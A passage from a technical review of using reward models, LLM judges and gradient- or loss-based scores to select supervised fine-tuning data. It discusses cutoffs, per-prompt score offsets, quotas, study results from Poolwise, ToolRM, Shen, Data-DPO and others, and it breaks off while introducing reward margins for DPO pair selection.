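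### How far a cutoff moves the data

If the pooled scores follow a normal distribution and the developer keeps the top fraction $q$, the mean score of the kept answers rises by

$$\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

standard deviations, where $z$ is the height of the cutoff above the mean, in standard deviations, and $\varphi$ is the normal density. Keeping 30 percent puts the cutoff at 0.52 and raises the mean by 1.16. Keeping 10 percent puts it at 1.28 and raises the mean by about 1.75. Every example above the cutoff becomes $1/q$ times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the original pool is $\ln(1/q)$, or 1.20 nats at 30 percent and 2.30 at 10 percent, whatever the distribution of scores.

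For the same divergence, a cutoff raises the mean score less than best-of-n selection does. It achieves 75 percent of the largest possible rise at 1.20 nats and 82 percent at 2.30, compared with 91 to 93 percent for best-of-n selection at the sizes considered earlier. A cutoff gives equal weight to every answer above it and discards every answer below it, even when their scores are close.

The larger difference is that a cutoff also changes which prompts remain. The divergence splits into two parts:

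$$\text{KL}_{\text{total}} = \text{KL}_{\text{prompts}} + \text{average KL}_{\text{answers to a given prompt}}.$$

Best-of-n selection keeps one answer to every prompt, so its first part is zero. In pool filtering, the size of the first part depends on the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this share on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The share was between 0.45 and 0.65 for the eighteen reward models and LLM judges in its main audit, and 0.26 for the human ratings.

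Suppose the share is one half, and that the prompts' average scores and the individual answers' deviations from those averages are normal and independent. Then half of the 1.16 rise comes from keeping prompts with higher averages, and half from keeping better answers to a given prompt. If a prompt's average is one standard deviation above that of the typical prompt, the filter keeps about 60 percent of its answers. If the average is one standard deviation below, the filter keeps 4 percent, and a prompt with four answers has an 85 percent chance of having them all removed.

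### Testing the filter itself

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their protocol, also called Poolwise, around the filtering decision. Given a pool of answers, a score for each and an independent measure of quality, it keeps the highest-scoring answers and reports their mean quality. It records accuracy within prompts separately. Their main test used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each and kept 454 of the 1,512 answers (30 percent).

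The six core reward models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. The sets they selected had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for sorting by the human ratings themselves. The reward models therefore achieved 41 to 56 percent of the possible improvement. This probably understates their performance. Only one annotator rated each answer, so sorting by the ratings also favors answers that happened to get a generous annotator, which no reward model could predict.

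To see what the offsets contributed, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed them. They had two small language models write twelve new answers to each prompt, then subtracted the mean score of those twelve from the score of every candidate for that prompt. This step, which they call reference centring, shifts the scores of all the candidates for a prompt by the same amount, as in the example above, so their order doesn't change.

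Centring lowered the mean helpfulness rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The change equals the fraction of answers replaced multiplied by the difference in mean rating between the new answers and the old ones. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, centring replaced half of the selected answers, which averaged 3.31, with answers that averaged 2.65, so the change was 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Depending on the model, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and most of those places went to the third with the worst-rated answers.

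The offsets therefore held information about quality, even in models whose training loss ignores offsets. The two largest drops came from models trained only on pairs. The models seem to get much of this information from reading the answer together with its prompt. With the original prompts, a prompt's mean score correlated with its mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

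LLM judges behaved similarly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 selected sets that averaged 3.23 and 3.26, and centring lowered those averages by 0.10 and 0.22 points. The researchers also tried to improve on the raw scores by fitting separate weights for a prompt's average and for each answer's deviation from it, using ratings from half of the prompts. On the other half, this reweighting changed the helpfulness of the selected answers by between −0.011 and +0.018, which is no clear benefit.

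Most of the remaining shortfall, 0.36 to 0.48 points, also came from how many answers were kept for each prompt, although some of that is again due to chance in the ratings. If a developer kept each model's ranking of the answers to every prompt but used the human ratings to decide how many to keep for each prompt, the kept set would come within 0.06 points of the upper bound.

A better-rated set may still be poor training data, as another of the study's tests shows. The test used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. The pool held six answers to each of 541 prompts, and centring lowered the share of kept answers that complied by 0.06 to 0.11. But all six answers complied on 218 of the prompts, so a filter could keep 30 percent of the pool and reach perfect compliance by drawing only on those prompts. That set would train a model only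 on instructions that the small models that generated the answers already followed every time.

### Why the best ranker did not select the best set

A reward model that learns from ratings does have a reason to get its offsets right. Let one prompt have $n$ answers with scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, and let $e_j = r_j - h_j$ be the errors. The mean squared error splits into

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2,$$

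where bars denote averages over the prompt's answers. If people rate two answers 4 and 3 and the model scores them 2 and 1, the first term is zero and the second is 4. The order is right and so is the gap, but the level is two points too low.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with three versions of this loss. The first used both terms with the correct mean ratings, the second shuffled the mean ratings among prompts, and the third left out the second term. They trained each version five times at each model size on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, then tested the models on 1,123 other prompts, where random selection gives 2.85.

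| Parameters | Mean ratings in training | Mean rating of the top 30 percent | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | left out | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | left out | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version without mean ratings ranked answers to a single prompt most accurately, but it selected a worse set than the version with correct mean ratings. At the larger size, its set was worse by 0.118 points (interval 0.072 to 0.160), and it was worse in all five pairs of runs.

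The version without mean ratings was trained only on differences between answers to the same prompt, which are all that the accuracy figure measures. Training didn't set a target for its average score on each prompt, so more of its places went to prompts with mediocre answers. That mistake can't lower accuracy within prompts, just as adding 2 to every score for prompt B changed no comparison within B. The accuracy figure also omits prompts whose answers all have the same rating, because they offer no pair to rank, but those answers still compete for places in the pool. When the researchers chose among nine scorers by selected quality instead of accuracy, they gained 0.040 points on fresh prompts, but the gain vanished once they removed the 57 prompts with four equal ratings.

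A second experiment, with training data from the newer HelpSteer2, included a Bradley-Terry model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct mean ratings selected a set from the pool that was rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's. When each model picked the best of four answers to every prompt, the difference was 0.016, with an interval that included zero, so a developer could have used either one for best-of-n selection. But these models were small, and larger pairwise models can do much better. The three in the main test selected sets rated 3.20 to 3.27, close to the 3.28 to 3.33 for the models trained on ratings.

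Comparisons between answers to different prompts can also constrain the offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons. If an annotator compares an answer to prompt A with an answer to prompt B, the difference in score includes $c(A) - c(B)$, so the offsets no longer cancel. The paper also shows that, when scores are normally distributed, two answers to different prompts differ more in reward on average than two answers to the same prompt, which should make the better one easier to identify. In practice, people may struggle to compare answers to very different prompts, such as a good recipe and a passable proof.

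In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 answers from real conversations, without using comparisons. A language model inferred from the user's later messages how satisfied the user was with each answer, on four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer exceeds each of the lowest three levels, and the answer's score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

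Every answer is then scored on one scale, but the scores also reflect whatever annoys users. Some users had complained about justified refusals, and correcting 572 such labels raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at preferring refusals for sensitive requests from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. In the HelpSteer test, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model selected a set rated 3.24, within the range of the six core models, so a common scale of user satisfaction showed no advantage there.

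### Reusing a cutoff

A developer who scores data in batches might prefer a fixed cutoff to a fixed fraction. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff for each of the six models that kept about 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same cutoffs kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half and, for five of the six models, 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2. A developer who expected 30,000 examples from a batch of 100,000 might therefore have received 60,000.

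The extra answers may have been good enough to keep. Those that passed on HelpSteer2 had mean ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, close to the 3.17 to 3.38 of the answers that originally set the cutoff. But the two collections differ in their annotators and rating procedures, so equal ratings don't necessarily mean equal quality. A developer who needs a training set of known size should recompute the cutoff for each batch, though this means accepting worse answers whenever the batch is worse.

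### Llama 3's filter and the effect of quotas

For Llama 3, Meta filtered examples across prompts as well as using rejection sampling. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an example counted as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model acting as a judge gave it the maximum score. The judge rated general English for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code for bugs and whether it met the user's intention.

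The two signals often disagreed. The team accepted an example if it passed either one because this rule had the best recall on an internal test set, meaning that it found the largest share of the good examples. High recall is unsurprising, since a rule that accepts either signal can't find fewer good examples than one signal alone. The rule also accepts every bad example that only one signal would have rejected, and Meta's account of the filter doesn't say how many there were.

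The team then grouped similar conversations and ranked each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. They went down each ranking and kept only conversations that were sufficiently different from those already kept. A hard conversation could therefore rank above an easier one with a higher quality score, which works against the bias towards easy prompts that a reward score alone can produce.

A per-prompt quota is a stricter remedy. It keeps the best $k$ answers to each prompt, so the offsets no longer affect which answers are kept. With a quota of one in the earlier example, the first answer to A and the first answer to B are kept both before and after the shift. But a quota also keeps answers to prompts that have only poor ones. In one half of the HelpSteer prompts, the answers that the reward model ArmoRM ranked first for each prompt averaged 3.24. Its top 30 percent across prompts averaged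 3.40, even though the quota kept only 25 percent.

Quotas per prompt are also useless when each prompt has only one answer, since they would keep every answer. A developer could instead set a quota for each topic or type of prompt and filter by score within it. This would help where scores differ between groups but answer quality does not. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared answers to the shorter and longer halves of single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts. All seventeen scorers they examined gave lower average scores to the answers in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, but human ratings showed no clear difference. A single cutoff would therefore remove a larger share of the answers to longer prompts, which separate quotas for the two halves would prevent.

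It is still unclear whether filtering by raw score or spreading the selection more evenly over prompts gives a better fine-tuned model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected 30 percent of a training pool by raw score and, separately, 30 percent by centred score. The two sets shared a little under half of their members. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO, using 2,449 preference pairs per run. Judged by LLMs, both models won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model, and neither clearly beat the other.

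This does not show that the filters are equivalent. Neither run clearly improved the model, so the choice of filter had little effect to change. The judges were also unreliable, because swapping the two answers in the judge's prompt left the verdict unchanged for only 8 to 27 percent of prompts. A larger test might also find that the result depends on the pool. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared reward-filtered subsets with random ones of equal size while training an evaluation model, and found large gains on some datasets and weaker effects on others.

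## Whether fine-tuning on a filtered pool gives a better model

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training test was too small to settle whether filtering a pool by reward produces a better model. *ToolRM* provides stronger evidence. Its model trained on the 8,000 highest-scoring of 16,000 examples beat the one trained on a random 8,000 by an average of 4.1 points across six tool-calling benchmarks.

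| Benchmark | Starting model | All 16,000 | Random 8,000 | Top 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | 49.6 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | 38.0 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| NexusRaven | 64.8 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| API-Bank, level 1 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 49.9 | 63.7 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 66.2 |
| SealTools | 37.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 73.7 |

The model trained on the selected half scores 13.8 and 12.1 points higher than the model trained on the random half on the two levels of API-Bank, a benchmark built from dialogues. On the other four benchmarks, the random-half model is slightly ahead, with an average of 61.7 against 61.3. API-Bank is also where fine-tuning did harm. None of the three fine-tuned models beat the starting model on either level, and training on the random half lowered the level 1 score by 18 points. So in this experiment, selection mostly reduced the loss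 of a skill the model already had.

*ToolRM* attributes the random half's weaker results to the low-quality examples that random sampling includes and the good ones it misses. The filter may also have changed the mix of sources. The pool combined four datasets, and if the reward model scored one of them higher on average, the selected half would contain more of it. A random baseline with as many examples from each dataset as the selected half would distinguish between the two explanations. SealTools was one of the four datasets, which probably explains why every fine-tuned model nearly doubled its score on the SealTools benchmark, whichever examples it was trained on.

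The scorer suited the task unusually well. It was a 14-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 180,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect tool call from datasets that did not overlap with the pool. Its training loss also included a term that discourages arbitrary offsets between prompts:

$$0.01 \,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2.$$

If the correct call scores 3 and the incorrect one −3, this penalty is zero. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raises the penalty to 0.16. Training therefore pulls the midpoint between the correct and incorrect calls' scores towards zero on every prompt, so scores for different prompts share a reference point. A general reward model trained without such a term might select a worse half of the same pool.

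The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper reports only one result for each training set, so it is unknown how much a different random half or a new seed would change the API-Bank results.

### How much there is to remove

How much a filter can help depends on how many bad examples the pool contains. If 5 percent of a pool is bad, a random half will also be about 5 percent bad, so even a perfect filter makes the training set only slightly cleaner. If 40 percent is bad, a perfect filter makes a large difference. Real examples don't divide neatly into good and bad, but the same reasoning may explain why a reward model helps on one dataset and does little on another.

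*Atla Selene Mini*, which describes an LLM judge with 8 billion parameters, reports this variation. The team assembled 577,000 training examples from 16 public datasets and used the reward model ArmoRM to filter only four of the largest, whose quality they suspected was uneven. To measure the effect of filtering a dataset, they trained one model on high-scoring examples and another on the same number drawn at random, for instance 20,000 each, and compared how well the two models' verdicts matched the labels in held-out data.

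The size of the benefit depended on the dataset, and the developers used these runs to choose each dataset's score threshold and to decide whether to include the filtered version. This is sensible practice, but picking the best of several attempts may overstate the benefit of filtering. The experiment is also an indirect test of supervised fine-tuning, because the training loss combined DPO with an SFT term. ArmoRM could not detect poor critiques, because it scored the raw data before the developers generated the critiques that the model learned to produce. The developers therefore used a separate prompted check to remove critiques that contradicted their own verdicts.

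A small experiment in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) suggests which end of the score range matters most. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and scored them with ArmoRM. They then fine-tuned two small models on the highest-scoring answers, the lowest-scoring answers or ordinary samples. The table shows the models' average win rates on two instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT models as judges.

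| Answer used for each prompt | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring of five | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary sample | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Lowest-scoring of five | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Training on the worst of five answers lowered results by 1.7 and 1.6 points, while training on the best raised them by only 0.2 and 0.7. The gains were smaller even though, if scores are symmetrically distributed, the best answer lies as far above the average as the worst lies below it. ArmoRM could evidently identify answers that make a model worse, but choosing the best of several decent answers added little.

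These gains come from rejection sampling, not pool filtering, and are small enough to be noise. If the pattern holds for pools, though, a developer should get most of the benefit by dropping the lowest-scoring examples. Keeping only the top few percent would discard much more data for a small further gain. ToolRM used a milder cutoff, at half the pool.

### An LLM judge against length and chance

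Much of the evidence that quality scores are a poor guide to choosing data comes from studies that scored examples with LLM judges rather than reward models. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) had ChatGPT rate every example in three public pools of instructions with answers (Alpaca, WizardLM and Dolly), then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the top-rated ones. Shen compared the results with models trained on the same number of random examples or of the examples with the longest answers.

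GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. The winning score is

$$1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{test prompts}},$$

so 1 means an even contest, and 1.10 means that wins exceeded losses by 10 percent of the prompts.

| Pool | Examples kept | Judge-selected against random | Longest against random | Longest against judge-selected |
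|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (52,000) | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 9,000 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM (70,000) | 4,200 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Dolly (15,000) | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Dolly (15,000) | 3,000 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Selecting answers by the judge's ratings beat random selection in four of the five comparisons, but selecting by length, regardless of correctness, beat the ratings every time. Models trained on the shortest answers did poorly, scoring between 0.15 and 0.21 against models trained on the full pools.

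GPT-4 may have preferred answers just because they were long, and a model trained on long answers tends to write long ones. Shen read 50 comparisons in which the length-selected Alpaca model had beaten the full-data model. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, which Shen also found more helpful. In four, GPT-4 chose the worse answer because it was more detailed. When Shen told GPT-4 to ignore length, 94 percent of its verdicts stayed the same. GPT-4 may have had little bias towards length, or the instruction may not have removed it.

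Benchmarks with known answers avoid the problem. Shen tested the Alpaca models on seven of them, covering knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The length-selected model averaged 49.9, the judge-selected one 48.1 and the random one 47.9. The advantage of selecting by length therefore did not come only from GPT-4's bias as a judge, but the advantage of selecting by the judge's ratings almost disappeared. The model trained on the full Alpaca pool averaged 46.2, lower than the 47.4 of LLaMA-2-7B before any fine-tuning. Any method that keeps a small part of Alpaca could beat the full pool on these benchmarks, as random selection did.

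Selecting the longest answers gives the model more text to learn from, but it also changes the mix of tasks. Among the instructions for Alpaca's thousand longest answers, 70 percent used "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". A reward filter that favours long answers can have both effects, so a model trained on its selection should have to beat the longest-examples baseline described earlier and, ideally, a model trained on random examples with the same total length.

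The Dolly results depended on how many examples were selected. With 1,000, the model trained on the judge's selection lost narrowly to the one trained on a random selection and scored only 0.78 against the one trained on the full pool. With 3,000, it beat both. Part of the reason is that two selections overlap less when each is a smaller share of the pool. A random 8,000 of 16,000 examples shares half its members, on average, with any other selection of 8,000, while a random 1,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 shares about 2 percent with any other selection of 1,000. The choice of examples therefore matters much more when few are selected, and a flaw in the score does more damage.

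### Answers that suit the student

A reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of which model will be trained on it. Xu and colleagues' main experiment suggests that an answer's usefulness also depends on the model being trained. They had twenty teacher models answer the same 100,000 prompts, then fine-tuned five smaller student models on each teacher's answers. Larger teachers often produced worse students than smaller teachers from the same family. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b-it for almost every student.

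A second test used a different set of 100,000 prompts. One student averaged 14.9 after training on the smaller Gemma model's answers, 13.2 on the larger one's and 5.7 on GPT-4's. Smaller teachers were not always better, though. The same student scored 16.2 with Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter model as its teacher and 12.1 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did poorly because its answers were shorter and so less popular with the GPT evaluators. If so, the result partly reflects the same preference for length that complicates Shen's result.

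They explain the rest by compatibility between teacher and student, comparing a large model's answers to a college textbook given to a primary school pupil. Their best evidence comes from the smallest Gemma model, the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, which learned more from the answers of its own instruction-tuned version than from those of any other teacher, including much stronger ones. This would be hard to explain if answer quality were all that mattered. The finding has little practical use, though, since a developer who has the instruction-tuned version doesn't need to train another.

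Their remedy is a compatibility-adjusted reward, which lowers the reward score of a teacher's answers according to the student's average loss on them. A higher loss means that the answers are less probable under the student model, so the adjusted reward is lower. The adjusted reward predicted which teachers would produce good students better than almost all the existing measures they compared it with. However, it ranks whole sets of answers, one per teacher. An average over thousands of answers can predict well even if the score for any one answer is unreliable, so the result doesn't show that the adjusted reward would be a good filter for individual examples.

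*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) selects individual answers without using a reward score. Its method, GRAPE, is unrelated to the reinforcement learning proposal of the same name mentioned earlier. The developer collects several answers to each prompt, computes the probability that the base model gives to each one, and keeps the most probable. This takes one forward pass per answer, in which the model reads the text without updating its weights. The paper reports that training on low-probability answers hurt the model. The prompts were the same, so this can't be an effect of choosing harder tasks.

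Without a correction for length, a filter of this kind would favour short answers, which Shen found to be the worst training data. Each further token lowers an answer's probability. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 70,000 and a 100-token answer about 1 in 5 billion. The benefit of fit is also limited, because the student learns little from an answer it would almost certainly write anyway.

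### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Two methods from 2026 try to measure how much an example would teach a particular model. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, let the model take a single training step and observe what changes. They draw a batch of 1,024 examples, record the model's loss on each, update the model once on the whole batch and record the losses again. An example's learning gain is

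$$g = \log \frac{\text{loss before}}{\text{loss after}}.$$

An example whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 has a gain of 0.22, and one whose loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 has a gain of 0.11. Sun and colleagues discard the updated model and repeat the procedure 16 times from the original model. They then label the example with the larger gain in each pair as preferred, and train a small network to predict these preferences for the rest of the pool.

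That network is built like a reward model and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but it predicts how quickly the model learns an example, not whether people would like it. The method's name refers to this network; the final model is trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. To choose the training set, the method scores each candidate by adding its predicted learning gain, a quality rating from an LLM judge, and a measure of how much its prompt differs from those already selected.

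Sun and colleagues tested the method on models that answer questions about images. They expressed each benchmark score as a percentage of the same model's score with the full dataset, then averaged those percentages. In each run of their ablation on Vision-Flan, which has about 186,000 examples, they kept 10 percent of the data.

| Basis for selection | Performance relative to full data |
|---|---|
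| Random | 95.3 |
| Learning gain | 92.3 |
| Learning gain and judge rating | 93.3 |
| Learning gain and variety | 99.3 |
| Judge rating and variety | 100.2 |
| All three | 102.6 |

Selecting examples by learning gain alone did worse than random selection. Sun and colleagues think it picks examples from a narrow, easy part of the pool. This is plausible because one update on a mixed batch probably helps most with examples that resemble many others. Adding a judge's rating hardly helped, but adding a preference for variety did. The judge's rating and variety together, without any information about the model being trained, gave about two thirds of the full method's improvement over random selection.

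Selecting for variety alone did not consistently beat random selection either. Shen tested selections spread evenly over 100 clusters of prompts, which scored between 0.89 and 1.11 against random selection. Variety seems to help mainly by counteracting the tendency of score-based selection to favor many similar examples.

None of the baselines in *Data-DPO* is a preference reward model. The closest is CLIP Score, which rates how well an image and a text match and does not account for variety. On Vision-Flan, selecting by CLIP Score did worse than random selection with 5 percent of the data (89.9 against 93.0) and 10 percent (94.1 against 95.3), but better with 15 percent (99.2 against 93.8). It did worst when the least data was kept, as did selecting by the judge's ratings on Dolly.

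The claim that 10 percent of Vision-Flan beats the whole dataset depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging percentage changes gives large weight to benchmarks on which every model does badly. With 5 percent of the data, the selected set raised the InfoVQA score from 15.5 to 21.3, a 37 percent gain, but lowered the score on the English version of MMBench from 55.7 to 46.4, a loss of only 17 percent. A plain average of the twelve results on a scale from 0 to 100 gives 38.9 for the full data and 37.6, 38.1 and 38.6 for the selected sets of 5, 10 and 15 percent. Selected data still beats random data on this average, with the random 10 percent set scoring 35.5.

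The second method needs a small set of examples from the task that the model should learn. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, build on an existing method called LESS, which compares gradients. A gradient is the direction in which an example would push the model's parameters. If $G_p$ is the gradient of a training example and $G_q$ that of an example from the target task, then one small training step on the first changes the loss on the second by approximately

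$$-\eta\, G_q^\top G_p,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on the target task should fall. The selected examples are therefore useful for that task, whether or not a person would rate them highly.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of LESS, computing full gradients for a large pool took 97 to 99.7 percent of the combined computation for selecting data and training on it. LESSER uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, which it can get from a forward pass, and this cuts the computation for extracting gradients by a factor of 9.7. That brings it closer to the computation a reward filter needs, which is also one forward pass per example, though through a different model.

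To test the similarity scores, Zhang and colleagues divided the pool into ten groups by score and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each. On Llama-2-7B, groups with higher scores generally produced a lower loss on the target task, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The effect on benchmark scores is less clear. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of 197,196 and trained four models for five tasks. Benchmark scores under LESSER and random selection differed by 2.6 points on average, but this is an average of absolute differences, so it does not show which method did better. Zhang and colleagues report that LESSER frequently beat random selection, which is a weaker claim than saying it did so consistently. They also cite earlier evaluations in which the benefits of selection varied with the dataset and budget and were not always large enough to justify it.

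The supervised fine-tuning comparison in *LESSER* includes no reward-score filter, so neither paper shows whether measuring an example's effect on the model is better than scoring its quality with a reward model. *Data-DPO* suggests that the two measures can complement each other, but only when the selection also preserves variety.

### Selecting reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its final answer. Many developers train small models on traces from larger ones. These traces can run to thousands of words, so selecting them well can save a lot of computation. In the Greek experiment described earlier, selecting traces by a score for structure gave only half a point over a random quarter of them. In *AIR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead ask how much a trace depends on particular parts of a model.

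Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier words the model draws on when predicting the next one. Some heads mainly copy information from earlier in the text. Liu and colleagues identify these heads in an existing model, disable them by making them attend equally to all earlier words, and measure how much worse the model predicts each trace. A trace's score is the relative increase in its total loss, so a rise from 200 to 230 gives a score of 0.15. The method keeps the highest-scoring traces. Like reward scores, these scores are hard to compare across different kinds of prompt, so Liu and colleagues generally compare traces only within one subject or subset.

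In one study, researchers selected training examples from a pool of 59,000 problems with traces written by a Gemini model. They compared the result with random selection, the longest traces, a selection chosen for variety, and a set of 1,000 that other researchers had chosen partly by hand. They report higher accuracy than the simple baselines and accuracy comparable to the partly hand-picked set. Two of the test sets come from a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and the models had one attempt at each problem. One extra correct answer therefore moves a year's score by 3.3 percentage points, which makes small differences on those sets hard to trust.

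In one version, Liu and colleagues scored the Gemini traces, then replaced each selected trace with a new one from DeepSeek-R1 for the same problem. Any benefit had to come from choosing good problems, because the model was not trained on the scored traces. Other filters that seem to select good answers could also work by selecting good problems. A developer can check this by training on randomly chosen answers to the selected prompts.

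### Better after fine-tuning, worse after reinforcement learning

All the results so far measure a model immediately after fine-tuning. Developers of reasoning models often continue with reinforcement learning, and the best model after fine-tuning may not be the best after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models through both stages and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. They selected the shortest traces, the longest, random ones or mixtures, rather than filtering by reward, and kept the rest of the training the same.

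In Kang and colleagues' main example, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model improved faster during fine-tuning on the shortest traces than on random ones, but after reinforcement learning the model trained on the shortest traces was significantly worse. They explain that short traces resemble what the model would already write, so it learns them easily but gains little that it can build on later. The same problem may affect methods such as GRAPE, which choose answers for that resemblance, and reward filters to the extent that they favour easy prompts.

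Repeating the data can have a similar effect. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model for more passes over the same traces raised its score well above the base model's, but lowered its final score after reinforcement learning. Across a range of fine-tuning settings for a Llama model, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43 percent of the variation in the final score.

Kang and colleagues found a better predictor in pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. From $n$ attempts of which $c$ are correct, they estimate it as

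$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6 percent but a pass@64 of 69 percent. Reinforcement learning can make such rare successes common, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore improve by very different amounts under reinforcement learning.

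When Kang and colleagues compared training sets chosen in different ways, pass@64 after fine-tuning correlated with the final score much more strongly than pass@1 did. The rank correlations for pass@1 were 0.69 for the Llama model and 0.70 for the Mistral model, while those for pass@64 were 0.94 and 0.98. A correlation of about 0.7 still makes pass@1 a useful guide, but someone relying on it could easily choose the wrong one of two closely matched training sets.

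It is not known whether reward-filtered data have this problem. They might, because hard selection leaves less variety among the training answers, but removing incorrect or incoherent answers could raise pass@64 as well as pass@1. A developer can test this with little compute by comparing the filtered and random models on pass@64 before starting reinforcement learning. The evidence comes only from mathematics with a verifier, and Kang and colleagues did not test other forms of reinforcement learning or DPO.

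### Baselines and evaluators

Only the first three studies in the table scored data with a reward model, and of those, only *ToolRM* filtered a pool for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The others give indirect evidence, by testing an LLM judge or by showing what else matters when selecting data.

| Study | Basis for selection | Equal-size random baseline | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
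| *ToolRM* | Reward model | Yes | Yes, known tool calls |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | Reward model | Yes | Yes, held-out labels, but the developers also used the results to set thresholds |
| Xu and colleagues | Reward model, best of five answers | Yes, ordinary samples for the same prompts | Partly, GPT judges that may favour length |
| Shen | LLM judge, length or variety | Yes | Partly, GPT-4 judging data rated by ChatGPT; yes for the benchmarks with known answers |
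| Sun and colleagues | LLM judge, learning gain and variety | Yes | Yes, standard image-and-text benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gradient similarity to the target task | Yes | Yes, standard benchmarks, though selection used examples from the same tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Dependence on attention heads | Yes | Yes, problems with known answers |
| Kang and colleagues | Length | Yes | Yes, mathematics problems with known answers |

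## Choosing preference pairs and prompts by reward

DPO needs a chosen answer, a rejected answer and a prompt where comparing them is useful. A developer can use a reward model to select all three, usually guided by the reward margin.

The reward margin affects DPO only by deciding which pairs the developer trains on. The loss contains a different margin, which comes from the trained model's own probabilities:

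$$h = \beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r),$$

where $\rho$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss. This is the implicit margin. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sigma(-h)\,\nabla h,$$

so $\sigma(-h)$ acts as the pair's weight. At the start of training $h$ is 0 and the weight is one half for every pair, whether the reward model scored the answers 0.1 points apart or 10. If $h$ rises to 2, the weight drops to 0.12. If $h$ falls to −2, because the model has moved towards the rejected answer, the weight rises to 0.88.

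The reward margin indicates how likely the label is to be right, while the implicit margin shows how far a model has already learned that label. Four invented pairs show how much the two can differ. The third column uses the Bradley-Terry formula and assumes that the reward model is well calibrated.

| Pair | Reward margin | Chance that the label is right | Implicit margin | Weight in the next update |
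|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 95% | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| B | 3.0 | 95% | −1.0 | 0.73 |
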